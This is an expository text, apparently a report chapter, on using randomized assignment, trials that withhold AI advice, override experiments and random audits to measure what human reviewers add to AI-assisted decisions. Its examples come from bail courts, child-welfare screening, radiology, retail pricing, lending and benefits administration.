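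The standard check on random assignment is a balance test, which compares characteristics fixed before assignment. One version checks whether claimants' age or claim type differs by reviewer, which can reveal any kind of sorting. Another checks whether those characteristics predict how lenient the assigned reviewer is, which is better at detecting the most damaging kind, where weak claims go to strict reviewers. In Miami-Dade, defendants' characteristics strongly predicted whether they were released but did not jointly predict their judge's leniency.

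A balance test covers only recorded information. It will detect even a trivial imbalance in millions of cases but may miss a serious one in a few hundred, so the size of the imbalance matters too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) trained a model to predict which of 21 judges had received a case. If assignment was random, its predictions should be correct about 4.8% of the time. The paper also measured how strongly each feature varied by judge. Only 11 of 394 categorical features varied by more than a negligible amount, but immigration holds, defendants' poverty and certain offenses differed a lot between judges and could easily affect a bail decision.

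### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova and colleagues used the same kind of variation to compare bail judges with an algorithm that advised them. The court in their study runs day and night and its judges take turns, so a defendant's judge depends on when he is arrested. Within the same shift and period, the assignment passed a balance test on every recorded characteristic. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

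The algorithm adds up points for things like age, criminal record and pending charges, and it recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release. Overall, they overrode 18% of recommendations, six times the rate at the benefits office.

Angelova and colleagues could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. To get around it, they imagined a judge who releases everyone the algorithm scores below some cutoff. Under random assignment, the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) among the people she releases would be the rate for all defendants below the cutoff, whichever judge they had. Few real judges release all of these defendants, but many come close. The researchers therefore plotted each judge's misconduct rate for this group against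 her release rate, drew a line through the points and read off its value at a 100% release rate. Repeating this for different cutoffs gave them the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at each overall release rate. They could then compare every judge with the algorithm at her own overall release rate, so no judge looked worse merely for being lenient.

On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Among judges with the same release rate, the misconduct rate was 6.6 points higher at the 90th percentile than at the 10th. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% went on to some misconduct. Surprisingly, releasing everyone would have lowered that rate to an estimated 14.7%, although the number of incidents would have risen because more people would have been free.

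Random assignment made these estimates possible. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 points. Without random assignment, they could only have assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and the share could have been anything from 0% to 98%. The finding that nearly 70% of judges did worse than chance is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

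The result doesn't seem to depend on extending the line beyond the data. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the extremes for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result probably isn't explained by judges pursuing other goals either, because the law in that city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests or weighted incidents by their social cost.

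The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to rank them reliably, but the differences were not just luck, since a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. Experience did not predict which judges were better, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm did not consider, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release.

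This is good evidence that some people add something to an algorithm and that most in this court do not, but it comes from one city and one simple scoring tool. Because the court showed every judge the scores, its data can't be used to tell how well those judges would have done without them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on criminal courts, reports mixed results from comparisons of human and algorithmic predictions.

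The same method could help the benefits office estimate how many of the 200 claimants denied against the AI's advice were entitled to benefits. Suppose the office assigns claims to reviewers at random and looks only at the 4,100 claims that the AI advises approving. Strict reviewers approve 92% of them, and 2.8% of the people they approve turn out to be ineligible. Lenient reviewers approve 98%, and 5.2% of the people they approve turn out to be ineligible. A straight line through those two points reaches 6% at 100% approval, so about 246 of the 4,100 claimants are ineligible.

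At the actual approval rate of 95%, the line gives about 158 ineligible people among the 3,900 approved. The other 88 or so must be among the 200 denied, so reviewers were right about roughly 90 of those denials and wrong about 110. That net loss of about 20 reduces the net gain of 60 from the claims they approved against the advice, so human review produces about 40 more correct decisions a month than the AI alone would. The office would get this estimate without letting the AI decide anything alone. The estimate would be rough, because a line through 20 reviewers is less certain than a line through 62. The method also works only because reviewers approve nearly all of these claims. Across all 10,000 claims they approve 40%, and extending a line from there to 100% would be guesswork.

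### How official lotteries fail

All of this depends on assignment being truly random, and official descriptions are not a reliable guide to whether it is. Several studies of the US patent office had assumed that applications reach examiners more or less at random within an art unit, a team that handles one area of technology. Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, tested this on 2.7 million applications by checking whether those in the same narrow technical class went to the same examiners more often than random assignment would produce. About 25% of the tests rejected random assignment at the 1% significance level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance.

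Supervisors have a lot of discretion in assigning patent applications. Some give the oldest application to whoever is free, while others match applications to examiners' expertise. Clustering was weaker in computing than in chemistry or biotechnology. Even within a narrow class, two applications from the same company were 2.5 to 5.3 percentage points more likely to share an examiner, against an average of 11%. More specialized examiners also granted fewer patents, possibly because they know where to look for earlier inventions. A manager who ranked examiners by strictness would therefore be partly ranking their technical fields. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s Increased Automation of Patent Assignments is Good* (2022) reports that the office has been automating how it matches applications to expertise, which is sensible but does not make assignment random.

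In disability hearings, judges and claimants' representatives found ways around the case rotation. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found representatives at 12 of the more than 165 hearing offices who had received at least 50 decisions in a year, at least half of them from one judge. An earlier audit found a judge who did 59% of his work with a single representative, when normal rotation would have produced about 11%.

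The most common reason was that judges could choose which remote towns to visit. One judge decided every case handled by a representative in Midland, Texas. A manager in Billings, Montana, said some representatives may have declined video hearings because they knew which judge would come in person and how often each judge awarded benefits. With one exception, the judges involved awarded benefits more often in these representatives' cases than they did overall. A representative with 45% of cases before one judge would pass the inspector general's test, so there may have been more sorting than it found.

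Ordinary scheduling can also make assignment less random. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, examined over 10,000 three-judge panels from 12 US appeals courts. For each court, they simulated random panels 100,000 times and compared the number of Republican appointees on the real and simulated panels. Four courts differed from chance at the 10% level. If all 12 courts assigned judges randomly, about one would differ this much by chance, and four or more would do so only about 3% of the time. Chilton and Levy suspect benign causes, such as holidays, recusals and the need to space out sittings. They tested how judges were grouped into panels, but not how cases were assigned to those panels.

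Analysts can sometimes correct for flawed random assignment by comparing only cases from the same place and time, as Angelova and colleagues did with shifts, but this can exclude most of the data. *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) used this approach in Philadelphia. Cases from the same courtroom and month differed far too much between judges for assignment to look random, as did cases from the same courtroom and hour. The balance became tolerable only among cases from the same courtroom and day with the same kind of legal representation. That left less than a third of the cases usable, so the study did not treat the judges as randomly assigned.

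Later transfers, like those between immigration judges, can undo even a perfectly random assignment. The Manhattan court's rules allow its chief judge to reassign any case if the judges involved agree. When a higher body returns an appeal, SSA usually sends it to the same judge as before, and it lets managers move cases when a judge is away for a long time. Righi and Simcoe could not see transfers between patent examiners because their data included only the latest examiner's name.

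### What a deliberate scheme should record

The benefits office can avoid most of these problems by keeping better records than a court does. For every claim, it should save the list of reviewers who could have received it and each one's probability of receiving it. Researchers who study courts have to reconstruct that list from rosters and dates, and in Philadelphia they couldn't. A saved list also lets the office keep sending claims to specialists. If four senior reviewers handle complex claims, the computer can record the claim type, choose randomly among those four and compare them only with one another. Claims that only one reviewer can handle can't be used to compare reviewers, and the office should count them.

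The random draw should happen after the claim is registered and before any reviewer or manager can open it, and the computer should record the result and the time. Some claims will have to bypass the draw, for example when a returning claimant should get the same reviewer. The office should mark these claims so that analysts can exclude them.

Every later reassignment needs an entry showing who gave up the claim, who took it, who asked for the change and why. Crediting each claim to the first reviewer drawn keeps the comparison fair, but it understates differences between reviewers if many claims move. Suppose two reviewers would approve 45% and 35% of claims, and each passes a random 30% of her caseload to colleagues who approve 40% on average. Their credited approval rates will be 43.5% and 36.5%, so a 10-point difference will look like 7. With a log of transfers, the office can see how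 many claims move and check whether the ones reviewers give away differ from the ones they keep.

The office can use the AI advice for a routine balance test, a measure most courts lack. As long as the AI produces its advice without regard to who will review the claim, every reviewer should receive about the same proportion of "approve" recommendations. The overall proportion is 41%, or about 205 of each reviewer's 500 monthly claims, give or take 22. In a typical month, one of 20 reviewers will fall outside that range by chance. A reviewer who receives 260 "approve" recommendations is probably getting claims by some route other than the random draw.

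## Trials that withheld the AI's advice or the human's judgment

Randomly assigning cases to reviewers shows how much decisions depend on who makes them, but not how an AI's advice affects those reviewers. A few organizations have also randomized whether people saw the advice or whether their judgment counted.

### Hiding a risk score from a judge

From mid-2017 to 2019, a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, hid a risk score from a judge in a random half of bail cases. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, adds up points for age and nine facts about a person's criminal record. It rates the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The judge chose between a signature bond, which lets people go without a deposit, and cash bail. A computer scored every case, including those where the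 judge saw nothing, so *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* could compare the judge's decisions with the recommendations in both groups:

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge and score both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge more lenient than the score | 195 | 162 |
| Judge harsher than the score | 89 | 70 |

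The judge's decisions differed from the score's recommendations in 30.1% of cases decided without seeing the score and 24.5% of cases decided after seeing it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even the lower rate is eight times the override rate at the benefits office. Seeing the score moved individual decisions toward its recommendations but did not make the judge harsher or more lenient overall. The judge set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it.

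To find out whether decisions improved, the researchers looked at two kinds of error. The first is giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, and the second is requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but it must fall by as much as the number of signature bonds given to people who then commit no new crime rises, just as with wrong denials at the benefits office.

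*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports counts that illustrate this. With the score hidden, 211 of the 943 cases ended in a signature bond followed by a new crime, and 494 in a signature bond and no new crime. With the score shown, the figures were 202 and 503 out of 948. The share of cases with a signature bond and a new crime therefore fell by 1.1 points. The share with a signature bond and no new crime rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary bail fell by 0.7 points. Together, that makes about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 either way. After adjusting for case characteristics, the researchers also found no significant improvement, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants.

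The trial had no AI-only arm, but its data still limit how well the score could have done alone. In 195 of the 943 cases the judge decided unaided, the judge granted a signature bond when the score recommended cash bail, and the researchers could see how those people behaved. In another 89, the judge set cash bail when the score recommended a signature bond, so it is unknown how those people would have behaved if released on one. Even if all 89 of those bail decisions were unnecessary, the score would have produced more unnecessary bail than the judge as long as more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble.

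Researchers can narrow the limits further by including the cases where the judge saw the score. If the judge set cash bail for most defendants of a certain type in one group but granted them signature bonds in the other, researchers can use the second group to see how such people behave. With both groups combined, they found that the score alone would have set substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge. The difference in the other kind of error, a signature bond followed by a new crime, was generally not significant. The judge was the better choice for anyone who considers unnecessary bail at least 1.78 times as bad as that error. With less weight on unnecessary bail, the data didn't show which was better, and the researchers tried no weight at which the score alone was the better choice.

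The researchers also used the trial's data to test Llama 3, a now old open language model that played no part in the trial. They gave it the facts behind each score and asked it to decide. It too set far more unnecessary bail than the judge. But the judge, unlike Llama 3, also had a police affidavit and could hear from a defense lawyer about the person's family and job, so the result is weak evidence about what a 2026 model with the full file would do.

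The researchers also looked for a rule for when to show the score. The best simple rule was to show it only when several of the risk ratings were high, which lowered the error rate by just 1 percentage point compared with never showing it.

The trial's largest limitation is that it studied only one judge. Another judge might have ignored the score completely or always followed it. The 1,891 cases are interim data, about 40% of those enrolled. The researchers included only first arrests, partly to reduce spillover from earlier cases.

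### A tool that helped although people didn't follow it

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a larger trial with a more encouraging result. It took place in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to read new reports of child abuse and neglect. The teams send an investigator to about 30% of the families. The county gave them a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20 according to the predicted chance of removal to foster care within two years. A score of 15 means a 14% chance, and a score of 20 means 48%. The tool summarizes the family's records, nearly all of which the workers could look up themselves, but it does not use the latest caller's allegations.

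The Colorado trial randomly assigned each household to have the score available or hidden, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. This was a good decision because it avoided a problem in a similar trial at another agency, which randomized by team and day. Families with many reports in that trial had more chances to land in the treated group, which made the groups harder to compare. The Colorado trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children and about 170 workers. Teams could choose whether to consult the tool, and they recorded a score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

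Grimon and Mills measured results with statewide hospital records. This avoids much of the selective labels problem, because a child who breaks an arm goes to hospital whether or not anyone investigated the family. Children whose teams had the tool averaged 21% fewer injury admissions, or about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. The p-value of 0.068 corresponds to a 95% interval from about 43% fewer admissions to about 2% more. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046).

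That is decent but not overwhelming evidence of a benefit. The researchers chose the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, and a plain count of the relevant visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.10). All six measures did move in the right direction, though. A temporary fault also provided a natural check. It stopped the team from seeing the score when they tried to look it up for 11% of the children assigned to the tool, and those children fared about the same as the control group.

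The tool changed which children the teams chose to investigate, but teams with the tool did not investigate more families, or more of the families with high scores. The investigation rate hardly varied with the score in either group. Among the children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the tool was available (p ≈ 0.07). The two groups began alike, so this suggests that the teams got better at recognizing which children they could safely leave alone.

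The teams' meeting notes offer a possible explanation. With the tool, mentions of siblings or custody and words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", each appeared about 4 percentage points more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The benefits appeared almost entirely in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

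An override rate would have been useless here because the tool made no recommendations. If the county had counted a high score as advice to investigate, it would have found that the teams largely disregarded it, and might have scrapped a tool that was probably protecting children.

The county could not run an AI-only arm, for both legal and practical reasons. State law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history, and rules it out when the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what the algorithm would have done alone. They took the control group, ranked the children by score and supposed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30%, the same share as the teams did. This divided the children into four groups:

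- Where the teams and the algorithm agreed, either to investigate or not, the researchers used the outcome they had observed.
- Where the teams investigated and the algorithm would not have, they assumed that the child would have done no worse without the investigation. This favors the algorithm.
- Where the algorithm would have investigated and the teams did not, they assumed that an investigation reduces harm by some amount R. A child with observed harm y then has harm y − R, or the lowest possible value if that is higher. They repeated the calculation for many values of R.

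For realistic values of R, children did better when teams had the tool than they would have under the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract concludes that people and algorithm together would outperform automation, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The assumptions favor the algorithm, so the true gap is probably larger than the estimate. But the people also knew the allegation, and the tool's designers never meant it to decide alone. An AI that could read the caller's report might do much better.

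### Good advice that did not help

Researchers can vary nearly everything when they use old cases, but they had less freedom in Dane County and Colorado, where the decisions were real. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the fact-checking experiment described earlier.) The radiologists sometimes saw an AI's estimates of how likely various conditions were, sometimes the patient's clinical history, and sometimes both or neither.

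The researchers used three designs because each has a weakness. In the first, 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 under each of the four arrangements, in random order. No radiologist saw the same patient twice, so the researchers could not see how advice changed one person's reading of one X-ray. In the second, 33 radiologists read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four arrangements, with at least two weeks between repeats to let them forget. In the third, 35 radiologists read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. They could not remember the AI's estimate during the first reading, but a changed answer could come from either the advice or the second look. The main results were similar in all three designs.

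Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. This avoids the problem of selective labels because the panel assessed every patient, though the panel can be wrong. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. When they saw its predictions, they moved their own estimates about 18% of the way toward the AI's. Yet on average they came no closer to the panel's answer, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

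The average effect combines gains and losses that cancel out. Advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. It did harm when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist, working alone, would have been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. A person should convert their own estimate to odds and multiply those odds by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose that a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist looks at the X-ray and puts the chance at 5%, and the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's estimate raises the odds from the base rate of 1:9 to 3:7, or nearly fourfold. If the radiologist applies all of that increase to her own estimate, she arrives at about 17%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same X-ray, and it may reflect a faint shadow that she has already considered and dismissed.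 In that case the AI's estimate adds little information, and she should have stayed near 5%.

The researchers found that radiologists treat the AI's reading as independent of their own and also give it too little weight. If they only gave it too little weight, the advice would still help, but less than it could. Treating the two readings as independent is more serious, because it can make a decision worse than it would have been without advice. Given both mistakes, the researchers calculate that a hospital should usually send a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's estimate, and rarely to a radiologist who does.

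These were exercises that didn't affect any patient's care, though the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. The AI is also an academic model from 2019. Still, the participants' decisions moved toward the advice of an AI that was more accurate than most of them, and the decisions did not improve. A manager at the benefits office who saw reviewers' decisions move the same way would naturally assume that they had improved, and could be wrong.

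AI advice can also help radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The trial also shows that a health service can randomly assign AI support on a very large scale during ordinary work.

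### Letting people override the AI, or stopping them

The trials described so far withheld the AI's advice from human reviewers. Other trials removed or limited the reviewers' judgment, which comes closer to showing what reviewers contribute.

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, did this with investment advice at a large German savings bank. First, 27 bankers each assessed ten personal loans as possible investments, before and after seeing an AI's rating of the default risk. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Their accuracy was 3 points lower than the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23), so by the usual measure of human contribution they added nothing detectable.

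The researchers then randomly assigned 130 customers to three groups and gave them advice on ten loans. One group received advice from the AI alone. The other two received advice from a banker working with the AI, but one of these groups was told it was the banker's own. Customers who were told that a banker and an AI had worked together followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often than those who were told it came from an AI. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, the rates were 79% and 68%. Leaving out any mention of the AI made no significant difference, so customers were apparently responding to the presence of a person rather than to a belief that two advisers are better than one.

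Here the extra trust made customers better off because seven of the ten recommendations were right. Presumably it would also have made them follow bad recommendations more often. The trial was small and used money that the researchers supplied, with a lottery deciding whose investments were real. But it suggests that people contribute something that a comparison of accuracy would miss. If the benefits office ran an AI-only arm without telling claimants, it could learn whether the reviewers reduce errors, but not whether claimants accept a denial more readily when a person has made it.

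Retail companies can withhold human judgment more freely than courts, because few laws stop them from overruling their own managers. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets discounts and category managers can override it. Their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that let managers propose overrides as usual and then blocked a random share of them. This design is more efficient than a standard AI-only arm because it randomizes only the prices that managers wanted to change.

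The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the business risk, it included only overrides that the company's calculations predicted would do badly. Blocking them raised profits. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides of every kind, which reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits. Overrides that looked promising in advance raised profits, and those that looked weak seemed to lower them, though the decrease was not significant on its own.

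The first experiment tested only the managers' least promising decisions, so its result alone would have made them look like a liability. The second experiment's average is misleading in the opposite way, because good and bad overrides offset each other, leaving overall profit near zero. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the company block the weak overrides and keep the rest. The managers know about fashion trends that are hard to put into data, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can adjust it to local demand.

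*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) reports on a trial at a car-parts retailer that tested whether merchants should be free to overrule a decision tool. Their overrides lowered profits overall. But the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had less history to learn from.

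The results of two lending experiments differ more sharply. *Rise of the Machines* describes a large car-loan company that randomized between algorithmic and human underwriting. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates. Profit is the more informative measure, because a lender can always reduce defaults by rejecting more applicants. Human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also wider where underwriters had more reason to serve their own interests instead of the lender's.

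Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the reverse by adding human judgment to an automatic score. They worked with a company that sells credit scores to businesses and gave a random half of its lenders a slider for adjusting the score. Sutherland (2021) reports in *Technology is changing lending* that when these lenders departed from the recommended credit line, late payments fell more and customers placed larger orders. Discretion therefore improved results in this kind of lending, although removing people improved them in another.

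Even companies can be reluctant to run an AI-only arm. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, researchers built a model that imitates a salesperson's past pricing. Ideally, they would have let it set prices by default, but the retailer thought this too risky. The researchers instead showed the model's price as a recommendation on a random share of more than 2,000 price quotes over eight business days. According to Huelden and colleagues' summary, the recommendations raised profits. An AI that only copies its users can apparently help them, probably by applying their own rules more consistently than they do.

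What people contribute may also depend on how their employer asks them to use the AI. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. The kind of officers and AI did not change, so a low measured human contribution may reflect the instructions people were given rather than how much they could contribute.

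### Why each office has to measure for itself

The most striking disagreement is between studies of two bail courts. In Dane County, the judge set less unnecessary bail than the score would have set alone. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the disagreement to a single cause. One covers cash bail and the other release, and they use different scores and measures of error. Yet both tools are simple points systems for nearly the same decision, so a county deciding whether it needs its judges would have about as much reason to rely on one result as on the other.

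The best candidate for a general rule is that people add more when they know something the AI doesn't. The Colorado teams knew what the caller had alleged, and clinical history made radiologists more accurate. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a non-randomized study of small-business lending. Loan officers added more to profits beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions drew on more soft information (things that are hard to put into numbers), and less when they had conflicts of interest.

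But the rule fails for complex car loans, where it should work best. These loans ought to leave plenty of room for human insight, yet the human underwriters did worst on them. Private information helps only if people use it well and share their employer's goals. The benefits office could guess that its reviewers improve decisions because they speak to claimants, but it could not guess by how much, or rule out that they also make some decisions worse by distrusting handwritten forms.

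The trials also measure different things. The Dane County, Colorado and radiology trials measure what advice adds to people's decisions. The Zalando trial measures what people add to an algorithm when they choose where to intervene, and the car-loan trial compares an algorithm with a human process. A positive result in one comparison doesn't imply one in another. The score did not measurably improve the Dane County judge's decisions, but the judge still did better than the score alone at avoiding unnecessary bail. Most of the radiologists would have done better by copying the AI, even though its advice did not help them.

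Most of these trials also had a planned end. The bank's trial lasted two weeks for its staff and about two months for its customers, and the trial of price quotes lasted eight days. Dane County stopped randomizing in 2019, and a journal published the analysis of its interim data in 2025. By the time results are published, the organization has often changed its AI, its staff or its instructions, and any of these changes could make the results out of date.

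When the trial ended in March 2022, the Colorado county extended the tool to all families. This was reasonable, since the tool seemed to protect children. But the county no longer had a comparison group without the tool, so it could not tell whether the benefit lasted or would continue with a new version of the algorithm.

A small permanent control group would have kept that possibility open, but it would have produced results slowly. The comparison's precision depends on N × p × (1 − p), where N is the number of children and p is the share without the tool. The trial withheld the tool from about half the children, so p × (1 − p) was about 0.25. Withholding it from 5% would reduce that to 0.0475, so the county would need about 5.3 times as many children for the same precision. At the trial's rate of enrollment, that would take about seven and a half years.

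The benefits office is in a better position because it handles 10,000 claims a month and its outcomes are more common than serious injuries. Even so, it would make sense for the office to hide the AI's advice on a large share of claims for a few months, then reduce that share to 5% permanently. The large trial would show whether the advice helps, and the smaller share could reveal within weeks whether reviewers had started to agree with the AI much more than before.

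## Random audits and the running of a permanent scheme

A permanent scheme has to keep working through staff shortages, software updates and changes of management, which a short trial can often avoid. Government agencies that check random samples of their own decisions have decades of experience with these problems, and some of it is discouraging.

### Random and targeted checks

The US Social Security Administration checks some of its disability judges' decisions. A federal regulation, *§ 404.969. Appeals Council initiates review*, lets staff choose cases by random sampling or by "selective sampling", in which they look for problems or patterns of facts that make an error more likely. Staff may not use either method to pick out a particular judge or office.

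Suppose that 500 of the benefits office's 10,000 monthly decisions are wrong, and that 200 of those errors are among 1,000 claims from people with two employers. If the office checks 500 of the two-employer claims, it will find about 100 errors, compared with about 25 if it checks 500 claims drawn at random from the whole month. But if it checks only two-employer claims, it will miss all 300 errors in the other 9,000, and a manager who takes the sample as typical will put the error rate at 20% instead of 5%.

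The office can combine the two methods if it knows each claim's chance of selection. Suppose it randomly checks 250 two-employer claims and 250 others. It will find about 50 errors in the first group (20%) and 8 in the second (3.3%). Weighting each rate by the group's share of all claims gives 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3.3%, or about 5%. This recovers the overall error rate only slightly less precisely than a simple random sample of 500 claims would, and the office finds more than twice as many errors.

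Appeals are a poor substitute for either kind of sample. SSA tracks how often its Appeals Council upholds each judge's decisions, but GAO reports that this measure covers less than a quarter of them. It also misses nearly all wrong awards, because people rarely appeal a decision in their favor. Only about 2.6% of requests for review in fiscal year 2016 concerned awards.

SSA's random checks before payment have the opposite gap. They cover only awards, so they miss people whom a judge wrongly denied. SSA also checked a nationally representative sample of both awards and denials, but it reviewed just 600 cases in fiscal year 2015 and did not run the check in the next two years.

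### What counts as an error

The error rate in a sample also depends on the standard the checkers apply. The Social Security Administration's inspector general examined 275 cases from 44 disability judges and found quality problems in 216 of them, or 79%. The agency's Division of Quality reviewed those 216 and would have let 88 stand and taken some action on the other 128, or 47% of the sample. The inspector general estimated that only 38 cases, or 14% of the sample, would have ended in a denial or dismissal.

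*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress for GAO, describes random audits at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides about 100,000 disputes over US veterans' benefits a year. Each month, staff attorneys check about 300 randomly chosen draft decisions against checklists. They look only for "undebatable" errors, because they have to respect the judges' discretion. If most of the attorneys and their chief agree that a draft contains such an error, they send the judge a memorandum, which the judge is free to ignore. The Board does not track whether judges correct the errors before the decisions go out.

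By this standard, the Board's decisions under its newer appeals process were 91.9% accurate in fiscal year 2022, with errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts. But the court that hears appeals from the Board sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases it received between 2019 and 2022, most often because the Board had not adequately explained its findings. Both figures can be correct, because veterans presumably appeal the decisions that look weakest, and the court does not limit itself to undebatable errors.

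Unlike either figure, an audit holdout measures how often a second judge would have decided a case differently. In the earlier example, second decisions at the benefits office differ from the first on 20% of claims. Suppose only 3% of first decisions contain an undebatable error. An office that used the Board's method would report 97% accuracy. It would know that its reviewers rarely make such errors, but not how much a claim's outcome depends on who reviews it or on whether that person saw the AI's advice.

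### Random tax audits

Tax authorities use random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, which they can't learn from audits of people they already suspect. The IRS, the US tax authority, does this through its National Research Program. HMRC, the British tax authority, puts the American sample at about 13,000 returns a year, citing a 2019 IRS source.

The IRS also adjusts for unpaid tax that its auditors miss. If some examiners consistently find more unpaid tax than others on similar returns, the others are probably missing some, and a statistical model can estimate how much. HMRC tried to use this method on its own random audits but had too few cases per caseworker. The benefits office would likewise have too few cases per second reviewer to estimate how many errors each one misses.

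HMRC's *Enquiry Manual* gives several reasons for auditing at random. Random audits measure unpaid tax, improve the assessments that HMRC uses to target other audits, and ensure that it checks people who don't look risky. IFS, a British research institute, reports that 36% of the people whom HMRC audited at random over their 1999–2009 self-assessment returns had underpaid.

The other 64% went through an audit without having underpaid. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an ombudsman inside the IRS, calls such people "guinea pigs" who lose time, may have to pay a representative and may suffer emotionally. Complaints about this date back to at least 1995, when, according to the Service, proposals at a congressional hearing included paying people for taking part in the program's predecessor or waiving any tax and penalties that the audits uncovered.

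An audit holdout should burden claimants much less, because the second reviewer works from the existing file. That advantage would disappear if second reviewers asked claimants for new documents or interviews.

### Designing the scheme

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (updated in July 2025) advises departments to consider a randomized experiment first and use other methods if that isn't feasible or appropriate. Experiments are often easier with AI than with other government programs, because software controls who can use it and when. The guidance also recommends planning the evaluation before the AI is introduced, seeking ethical review, and repeating evaluations as the system changes.

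The guidance gives the example of an invented team of grant officers whose AI flags possible fraud. The department could randomize by officer, by day or by application. The guidance warns that officers might find it confusing to switch between working with and without the AI. The benefits office should take this seriously, since its reviewers would switch about once a day. But the office has only 20 reviewers, so a comparison between some who always have the AI and others who never do would be very imprecise.

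The office first needs to define which claims are eligible. It might exclude emergency payments and claims that the law reserves for a particular official. It should write these rules down before it starts and report how many claims they exclude. If they exclude 600 of the 10,000 monthly claims, the results describe only the other 9,400. If those 600 include most of the hardest claims, the scheme may miss much of what reviewers contribute.

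Ordinary computer code should make the random draws. After choosing a reviewer, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and hides the AI advice if the number is below 0.05. After the reviewer decides, the program draws another number and sends the claim to the audit holdout if that number is below 0.05. Nobody can know in advance which decisions the office will audit, because the program hasn't chosen them yet.

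With these settings, only about 25 claims a month would both have hidden advice and enter the holdout. The office would use those claims to measure how often two unaided people disagree, so it might send 20% of its hidden-advice claims to the holdout instead of 5%. That would give it about 100 such claims a month, and it could weight them to correct for their higher chance of selection.

The office should also check that the draw is working. In a month with 10,000 eligible claims, it should hide the advice on about 500, give or take 43. If it hides the advice on only 380, something has gone wrong.

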